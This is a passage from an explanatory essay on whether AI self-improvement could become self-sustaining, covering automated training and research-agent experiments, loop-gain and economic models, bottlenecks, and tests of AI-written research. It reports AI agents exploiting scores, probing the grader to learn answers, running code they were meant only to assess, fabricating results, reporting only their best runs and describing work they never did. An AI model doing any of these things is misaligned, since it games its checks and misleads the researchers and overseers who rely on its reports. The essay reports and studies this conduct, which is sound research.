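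Writing the evaluator can also take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. According to Laurynas Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, the company now offers AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers, who have to supply their own evaluators.

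### A better recipe for training

Amazon researchers automated a larger part of the work. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had agents run the post-training of a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters, or weights, for a public NVIDIA contest in logical puzzles. Each round went as follows:

1. Eight identical agents receive fresh copies of one training setup. One runs it unchanged to show how much scores vary by chance, and each of the others explores a different kind of change, such as the mix of training data.
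2. The agents edit the code and data, start the training runs, repair failures and test the resulting models.
3. Another agent compares the results, looks up the contest's public leaderboard and writes a report.
4. A "meta agent" reads the report and rewrites the instructions for the next round.

The recipe, the data and the instructions could all change, and each run produced new weights. The base model, the original setup and a set of rules stayed the same, and the meta agent could read the rules but not edit them. Shi and colleagues had first tried specialised agents that built on one another's unfinished work, as a human team might, but so many unnoticed differences accumulated that the researchers could not compare the results.

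The best scores after each round were:

| Round | Internal score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of roughly 4,000 entries. In round 3, the agents raised the internal score in ways that hardly improved the public leaderboard score, mostly by training on the type of puzzle where results had looked weakest. The meta agent then told them to look for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. The internal score fell, and the leaderboard score rose by another point.

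Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as the main result because the system discovered that its own measure was misleading. This is useful in an automated researcher, but people had already anticipated the problem, since the fixed rules required the meta agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. The system contributed by detecting the problem in a particular case and finding a remedy. The leaderboard was also not a completely independent test, because the agents consulted it after each round and could have adapted their choices to it.

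The Nemotron model got better at its task, solving logic puzzles, but it never took over the work of the agents that trained it, and those agents didn't change. The instructions were the only part of the research process that improved. Shi and colleagues present the work as one instance of an AI system post-training a "frontier-class" model, but that term overstates a 30-billion-parameter model. They have also run the system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results to compare with, and the contest result comes from a single campaign.

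*EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a system with nearly the opposite design. It keeps a memory between rounds and can revise the diagnostic tools it uses to judge training runs, so it begins to improve the evaluator as well as the model. On software engineering tasks, it beat a human-designed recipe by 4.39 points. This is a promising result for letting agents change their own diagnostic tools, though a system that can do so also has more ways to misjudge its own results.

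### Research agents that improve research agents

Weco AI set out to improve how well an agent does AI research, the ability that matters most for recursion. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, AIDE², which rewrites the agent's scaffold. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model, solving a scheduling-type problem or improving another agent's scaffold. The agent has a fixed dollar budget for each task, so it can't do better simply by spending more. In the outer loop, a second agent proposes a rewrite of the best research agent so far, and the system keeps the rewrite if it earns a higher average grade.

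The research agent sees one score while it works, but the system grades its final solutions on data the agent never sees. This precaution mattered because, over three runs, about a quarter of the working rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current best agent on the visible score.

In the main run, which lasted eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites. The models stayed the same throughout, with Claude Opus 4.7 proposing the rewrites and Gemini 3 Flash powering the research agents. People had chosen the tasks and the grading.

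Srikanth and colleagues then compared the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. The numbers 47 and 85 are the steps at which AIDE² found the two improved agents:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent 47 | Agent 85 | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
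| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains extended beyond the tasks used for selection, including to weather forecasting, which was unlike any task in the original set. They had mostly levelled off by agent 47, after which scores clearly improved only on ALE-Bench. The gains also depend on the model. With Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model than Gemini 3 Flash, agent 85 still beat the starting agent on ALE-Bench, but on MLE-Bench the difference was within one standard error.

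Agent 85 divided its effort among several strategies, whereas the starting agent always built on its best solution so far. It also sent the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts. Another new rule was meant to avoid choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but it never affected which solution the agent chose.

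The agents also exploited scores less often, although nobody had selected them for that. Srikanth and colleagues asked them to speed up small pieces of code, then ran the code inside a real training program. They counted a result as exploiting the score if the code crashed or kept less than half of its speed-up. The rate fell from 55 per cent (21 of 38 cases) for the starting agent to 32 per cent (12 of 38) for agent 85. The rate for Weco's own agent was 39 per cent, only three cases more than agent 85. When agent 85 found a grading script that crashed if any single test failed, it repaired the script.

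Despite the paper's title, the main run doesn't show whether the improved agent was also better at improving agents, because Weco's own agent proposed every rewrite and the discovered agents proposed none. The run resembles the control in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, where the original agent did all the editing.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. Starting from agent 47, they did three runs in which agent 47 proposed the next 50 rewrites and three in which Weco's agent did. They expect improvement to speed up only if the discovered agent is better at proposing rewrites than the agent that discovered it. Agent 47 reached an average grade of 0.780 and Weco's agent 0.782. Agent 47 seemed to need about half as many steps, but the runs varied too much to show that either was better. More runs might show which is better, but they consider them too expensive.

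## When would self-improvement keep itself going?

The ignition test was meant to show whether one round of improvement makes the next round bigger. It is based on the loop gain, which is how much research ability the next generation gains for each point the present one gained. Salvaggio compares the process to a microphone and its loudspeaker, where the loop gain determines whether the sound dies away or grows into a howl.

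Suppose a new training method adds 10 points to a system's research ability, and people then leave the system to improve itself. With a loop gain of 0.6, the better system finds improvements worth another 6 points, those lead to another 3.6, and so on. The additions shrink so quickly that the total approaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 25 points and never passes it. With a loop gain of 1.2, each addition is larger than the last.

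| Generation | Added at 0.6 | Total at 0.6 | Added at 1.2 | Total at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 12 | 22 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 19.6 | 14.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 21.8 | 17.3 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 24.8 | 51.6 | 259.6 |

If the loop gain is exactly 1, each generation adds another 10 points. This calculation doesn't depend on the system's starting ability. A mediocre system with plenty of easy improvements left could have a loop gain above 1, even if a brilliant system that had run out of them was below 1.

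### The criticality model

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences splits the loop gain into three parts. He measures research ability by how cheaply a system can do a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. His "recursive reproduction number" is

R = χa / σ

- **a** is the recursive gain, or how much a small increase in ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
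- **χ** (chi) is the fraction of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the successor.
- **σ** (sigma) is the hardness of the frontier, or how much less productive research becomes as the same small increase uses up the easier improvements.

If a small increase in ability would make research 3 per cent more productive, but only half of that gain survives and further progress becomes 2 per cent harder, then R is 3 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 and the improvement fades. If the company gets better at testing and integrating what its models produce, so that 90 per cent of the gain survives, R rises to 1.35, even though the model is no more capable than before and people may still be doing much of the work.

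In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, extra staff and compute speed up research without changing R, so fast progress is poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A loop whose R has just passed 1 may also look like ordinary progress for some time. The delay between an improvement and the better research it leads to limits how fast the loop can grow. If R is 1.2 and the delay is half a year, the extra progress takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much research the company does.

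R can also fall back below 1. Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has a limit and that improvements get harder to find as research nears it, until a breakthrough moves the limit. In his scenarios, AI can still improve a lot before then. Without feedback, the AI takes 96 years to get 80 per cent of the way to the limit, a point he labels superintelligence. With feedback but R always below 1, it takes 74 years. If R rises slightly above 1 for a while, it takes 25 years, and in his strongest scenario it takes 5.

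The loop may also run through several companies. Suppose two companies each gain 10 points. Each uses its own gain to add 7 more points, and learns enough from the other's gain to add another 4. Neither company would keep improving alone, but together they have a loop gain of 1.1, because each company follows its 10-point gain with an 11-point gain.

Nobody has yet measured a, χ or σ. Burtsev chose their values to produce different kinds of behaviour, and set the overall timescale from surveys of experts, so the years in his scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts.

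### The economists' model

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar condition from quantities that are at least partly measurable. Their model, first published in July, uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

(gA / gR) × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

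- **A** is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to train a model to a given level. **gA** is its growth rate.
- **R** is research effort, which combines human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. **gR** is its growth rate. (This R has nothing to do with Burtsev's.)
- **C** is the capability of the models, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. Each extra ECI point multiplies C by about 2.7.
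- **ε(R,C)** is the elasticity of research effort to capability, or how much better models add to research.
- **ε(C,A)** is the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

| Quantity | Value | How well people know it |
|---|---|---|
| gA / gR | about 1 | Efficiency, staff and chips each grow roughly threefold a year, but estimates for efficiency run from 1.5-fold to tenfold, and companies don't publish how they divide their spending |
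| ε(C,A) | about 6.5 | The best measured of the three, though it assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally |
| ε(R,C) | must exceed 0.15 | Almost no direct evidence |

We can see where the 0.15 comes from by following a 10 per cent gain in efficiency through the loop. The gain raises the ECI by about 0.6 points. If each point adds 15 per cent to research effort, effort rises by nearly 10 per cent, which in time produces another efficiency gain of about the same size. If each point adds less, the next gain is smaller.

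Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how much each ECI point has added to productivity so far. The ECI rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers have estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. That is probably too high, but even if it were correct, the gain would be about 9 per cent a point. Multiplying the three factors (1 × 0.09 × 6.5) gives a loop gain of about 0.6, which is the fading case in the first table.

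This result is sensitive to its inputs. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate, and nothing else changes, gA / gR is about 2.1 and the loop gain is 1.2. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would lower the loop gain. For example, OpenAI reported in July that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period when each new model seems to have helped researchers more than the one before. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

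### Ideas get harder to find

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more research to sustain the same rate of progress. Researchers can find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples from AI of improvements a company can't repeat, such as removing duplicated text from its training data.

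Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the ratio r = λ / β to assess whether automated researchers could multiply faster than ideas get harder. Lambda (λ) is how strongly the pace of progress responds to extra researchers, and beta (β) is how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. In the economists' model, r is the first factor, gA / gR. Once AI does all the research, doubling software quality doubles the effective number of researchers, assuming one AI that is twice as good counts as two. The other two factors then multiply to 1, so r alone is the loop gain.

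Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though two of the three 90 per cent intervals extend well below 1. Using the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast as today's after about a year and a half. The calculation assumes that r stays constant and that neither compute nor data runs short.

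The average λ is hard to believe because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling them could easily make progress less than twice as fast. Two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge, whereas two factories with the same design produce twice as many goods as one. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same and progress would still accelerate, but the tenfold speed-up would take more than two and a half years. The estimates also come from a period when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra compute.

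### The slowest step

Suppose a development cycle takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster but leaves the other 20 days unchanged. The cycle now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. The work that AI can't speed up takes over 70 per cent of the new cycle, up from 20 per cent. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the cycle would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never be more than fivefold. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies to science. If a fraction f of the work goes S times faster, the whole goes 1 / (1 − f + f/S) times faster.

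The remaining 20 days might go to decisions people still make, or to waiting for a training run, which can take three months or more for a frontier model. A company can avoid some of the waiting by repeatedly improving the same model in post-training.

The limit of five holds only while AI can't do the 20 days of work, and Duraisamy acknowledges that better AI could change the proportions. If each generation takes over part of what the last one couldn't do, the limit keeps rising. Tadepalli therefore distinguishes two necessary kinds of progress. Capability improves when AI can take over more research tasks, and efficiency improves when it does more work per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit the pace of research. When AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed amount of compute provides the same amount of AI labour, spread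 across more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, based on recent trends, including the length of the tasks that models can complete. Both must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. The 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations, but he says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. His more useful finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. He estimates that knowing how fast efficiency is really improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

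These figures look more favourable to an explosion than the economists' loop gain of 0.6, but the two are not directly comparable. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback has been so far, while Tadepalli estimates how strong it would eventually become if AI kept taking over tasks at the recent rate.

### Can cleverer research replace compute?

Tadepalli's model covers the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute needed for their experiments, which may be the larger problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that never reached a product, and 10 per cent to final training runs. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading company could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers if expert-level systems need no more compute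 to run than today's models do, but those researchers would all have to test their ideas on the same chips.

How much limited compute would slow self-improvement depends on whether research labour can substitute for it. If the two are needed in fixed proportions, more of one is useless without more of the other, but if they are interchangeable, more of either will do. Labour can probably replace compute only in part. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example with a seemingly plausible degree of dependence on compute, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. Progress could still speed up enormously before reaching that limit.

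Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labor can substitute for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their results range from the two being needed together to one readily replacing the other, depending on what is assumed about experiments. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the data suggest that a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion driven by software alone. Better algorithms alone wouldn't solve this, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest runs by the same proportion.

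Those who expect experiments to keep growing can point to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its gains are large when developers train with a lot of compute but small when they train with little, so a small trial could have understated its value. Those who expect substitution can reply that researchers already predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and that millions of AI researchers might improve those predictions. They might also find experiments that need less compute, or improvements that need no experiments.

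Cunningham and colleagues suggest a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the history. Companies whose compute grew every year had little reason to look for methods that work best with little compute. A company with a fixed supply of chips and abundant AI labour would have a strong reason to look for them, as university researchers already do. No company has been in that position, so past data can't show how well it would do.

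The dispute also rests on the assumption that extra AI labour is good labour. Tadepalli points out that many economic models treat quantity as a substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The experiment covered only one task, and the agents' results come from a single run, but it suggests that agents can run out of good ideas while they still have compute left.

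Better AI also brings in money that companies can use to buy more chips. This loop is slower than the one through software. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the wait for new computing capacity grows with the amount being added, which could make it harder to find compute for experiments.

### Three outcomes

Self-improvement can produce a one-off speed-up without keeping itself going. With a loop gain of 0.6 and no new staff or compute, a method that would add 10 points without feedback eventually adds a total of 25. Progress then stops until someone provides more outside input.

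AI companies keep adding staff and compute. If those inputs grow at a steady rate and the loop gain is 0.6, progress settles at 2.5 times the pace it would have had without feedback. The multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − loop gain), so it is 1.4 at a loop gain of 0.3 and 10 at a loop gain of 0.9. While the loop gain is rising, progress accelerates, and outsiders could easily mistake this for the start of an explosion. The acceleration that Anthropic and OpenAI report therefore doesn't show whether their loop gain is above or below 1. Even if a company's loop never sustains itself, the company could have much less time to test each model.

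**Runaway growth.** Above 1, progress accelerates even if nobody adds staff or compute, though perhaps not for long. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process it is good at until the other parts limit further progress. For example, if a piece of training code already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Runaway growth might also be confined to AI research and similar work with easily checked results, while the models' other abilities improve much more slowly.

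Some equations for runaway growth reach infinity on a particular date, but growth can run away without becoming infinite. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect friction to slow any real process long before that, producing an S-shaped curve. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that reaching infinity also requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero. If generations take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If each takes a year, only two fit, however large the improvements are. Even in the second case, growth can be faster than exponential, a possibility Ord thinks economic models have neglected. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible.

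## How does writing about AI research differ from doing it?

The case for a self-sustaining loop depends on how much AI systems can contribute to research, and what they write about it is a poor guide to that. A language model can describe a new training method in seconds, with a motivation, equations and expected gains, but the description would read much the same if the method didn't work.

### A ladder of outputs

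We can rank an AI system's outputs by how much each has to get right to count as a success.

| Output | What a good one shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a published method | The model knows the literature or can read it | Whether it would notice a mistake in the paper |
| Proposing an untested idea | It can combine known ideas into something plausible | Whether the idea works |
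| Writing an experiment plan | It knows what a test would involve | Whether anyone could afford the test, and whether the model would change the plan when results disappoint |
| Writing code that runs | It can turn a description into a working program | Whether the experiment answers the question |
| Running and revising experiments | It can learn from results | Whether the gain holds elsewhere, and whether the model could manage without a score to follow |
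| Choosing which problem deserves the work | It has research judgement | Very little, though it can take years to find out whether a choice was good |

The main step from writing about AI research to doing it is turning a plan into running code. An explanation, idea or plan succeeds if a reader finds it convincing, and a model can learn to write convincingly from the many papers in its training data. But code can crash, and an experiment can fail to improve the score however well the model argued for it.

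Even a working result doesn't prove that the model thought of anything new. METR (2026) discusses a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which four recent records had been credited to AI agents by April 2026. The ideas behind such records may already have been in the models' training data, through public code or papers. This hardly matters to a company that wants faster training, but it matters when forecasting what agents will do once the published ideas run out.

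Outputs that fall short of completed research can still be valuable. A plan that a model couldn't carry out might help a team that could, which is part of the argument for treating plans as a safety matter.

### What happens to ideas when someone tests them

The best evidence on untested ideas comes from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). It started with research ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from human researchers and some from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts had rated these ideas in an earlier study and preferred the AI ideas on every measure.

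Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea to carry out, 19 of them human and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent about 100 hours each on average. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method itself, and they wrote up the results in a short paper. A further 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. The average ratings, out of 10, were:

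| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended up lower, but whether that difference is significant depends on how the reviews are counted. If every review counts separately, the human ideas are significantly better on most measures. If each idea counts once, which seems the fairer test, none of the differences is significant. So we can conclude that the experts' original preference for the AI ideas didn't hold up after the experiments, but not that the AI ideas were worse.

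The reviewers' comments suggest why. People rating a proposal tended to assume the method would work, while people rating a finished project could see that it hadn't done much better than a simple alternative. They also noticed missing comparisons and high costs that nobody had considered at the proposal stage. The AI plans were also less realistic. Six called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the results. This had impressed the original raters, but the researchers replaced it with automatic grading to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed that change, and the conclusions were the same without those six.

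In most cases, ratings of the ideas before testing were only weakly related to ratings afterwards. For the AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. This is a good reason not to judge a model's research ability by how promising its proposals sound, even to an expert.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now a very old model, and prompting is a small part of AI research, but later work found a similar problem. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that automatically turned models' ideas into code and tested them in language model training. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes this kind of system, reports that over 90 per cent of the ideas from two Claude 4.5 models ran successfully in the pre-training tests. Getting the code to run was no longer the main obstacle, but many plausible ideas were ineffective,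 and searching through more of them usually soon stopped producing improvements. Training a model on the results improved its average idea but not its best ones, because it settled on simple ideas that were likely to work.

### Working towards a fixed score

Agents do much better when people have already decided what counts as success and a program can measure it. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems scored about 20 per cent on it in 2024 and nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

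Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

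Anthropic warns against reading this as a speed-up of real training, because the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Experts have already worked on the code that trains frontier models. When AlphaEvolve improved a piece of Gemini's training code, for instance, the whole training run became 1 per cent shorter. Comparing models with each other, and with people on the same task, is more informative than the multiple of 52.

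A more ambitious experiment covered the proposing of ideas as well as the testing. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem from AI safety, which is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered":

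(strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60 and the best possible score were 80, recovering 23 per cent of the gap would mean a score of 64.6, and recovering 97 per cent would mean 79.4.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They came up with their own ideas, tested them, and shared code and findings on a forum. Their best method recovered 97 per cent.

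This is an impressive result, but the comparison favors the agents. They could invent new methods, while the human score came from existing ones. They could also submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, which let them use the test partly as practice. Some agents exploited the scoring directly. One trick was to change the answer to a single question and work out the correct answer from whether the score rose. Another agent ran programs that it was supposed to assess without running them. The researchers found and disqualified such entries, but none of them had predicted these tricks.

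The methods also worked less well outside the setting where the agents had found them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics problems and 47 per cent on coding problems. The runner-up recovered 75 per cent on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect their simple adaptation of the method was to blame, and they tried only one. Anthropic also says it deliberately chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", because it had a single objective score to improve.

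In a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents' ideas were better than those of experienced people. They set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. For seven of the ten, they also collected ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after about six hours of searching on average.

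The researchers never saw a result, though, so they couldn't improve their ideas. The agents could improve theirs, and their reported score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, luck alone would put the highest score about two and a half standard deviations above the average. Luck can't explain the whole result, because the top-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But the experiment mainly compares one human guess with a long series of trials, and in real research people can run trials too.

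Anthropic suggests that running many trials might make up for a lack of taste (a sense of which ideas will work). I think this is the right lesson to draw from these experiments, but it applies only where trials take little time and compute and the score is trustworthy. An agent with poor taste can work through 149 failures if each takes half an hour on one chip, but 149 failed training runs of a frontier model would be too expensive for anyone.

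There are also signs that newer models do more than adjust settings. In a contest to train an image-recognition model quickly, the online post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule, while Claude Fable added new ideas to the leading solution.

### Papers that look finished

Some systems produce whole research papers, from the idea to the final text. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop in 2025, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold. The company Intology reported that the main ACL conference on language research had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people helped to prepare the manuscript. Undark's *What the Rise of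 AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that reviewers who didn't know the author was an AI system accepted three of four papers by Autoscience's "Carl", though these papers also had varying amounts of human help.

Acceptance of an AI-generated paper is weaker evidence of research ability than it seems. A paper costs little to generate, so a company can submit many and announce only the successes. If each had a one in five chance, ten submissions would produce at least one acceptance 89 per cent of the time. Reviewing is also partly random. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

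Reviewers may not notice a made-up result. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that the computer scientist Nihar Shah and colleagues tested two AI systems, AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. Both fabricated results when experiments went badly, and both ran an experiment several times but reported only the best outcome. Shah said it took "a lot of sleuthing" to find this.

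AI reviewers don't solve the problem of judging research quality. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an AI reviewer gave papers by Claude Code an average score of 5.45, just above the 5.42 it gave human submissions to a leading conference. But it gave the accepted human papers an average of 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34. Because this difference is so small, the scores are weak evidence of whether the AI papers were good.

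The largest experiment of this kind ran from August to November 2026, when agents in 35 laboratories produced 936 studies, mostly about AI. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses and designed the experiments. Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with recent human papers. According to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), the agents' work scored higher on experimental rigour (9.02 to 7.00) and lower on novelty (7.05 to 7.45). Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* shows a larger gap in novelty, with 89 per cent of the human papers introducing a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' studies. The agents tended to make small changes to existing benchmarks.

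The high score for rigour may partly reflect how it was judged. The study also found that when agents reviewed only a paper's text, they overlooked errors in the experimental code. One group of agents started a journal that reran the code, which exposed flaws that reviews of the text had missed.

### When the judges already know the question

Kirgis and colleagues tried to avoid the problems of peer review with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. One paper was about describing and controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for.

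Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own running costs, and additional computing for experiments. It did all the engineering without help. It read the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers who reviewed its work thought its first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but they rejected both of its papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

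In their first experiments, the agents tested good hypotheses on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, then dropped the hypotheses when the results were weak. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never started over. Their own AI reviewer rejected every draft and found many of the faults the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, one of the graders, wrote that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

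Two papers are a tiny sample, and the study has other limitations. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. The agents had to deliver a paper and could not report failure instead. A software bug also made one agent lose track of its work 14 times, though the other lost track only 5 times and did no better. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures, except that this agent spent its whole budget in about two days. They couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in this area.

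The results were even worse in a test with newer models and many more problems. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents received the original papers, their code and data, the directions to pursue and the full lists of conditions, with no time limit. None of the 135 papers the agents produced met all the conditions.

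Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, usually because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that its own records contradicted. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing on 11 of its 15 papers, but it was also the judge, so it graded its own papers along with the others. The check was also strict, since one failed item was enough to fail a paper.

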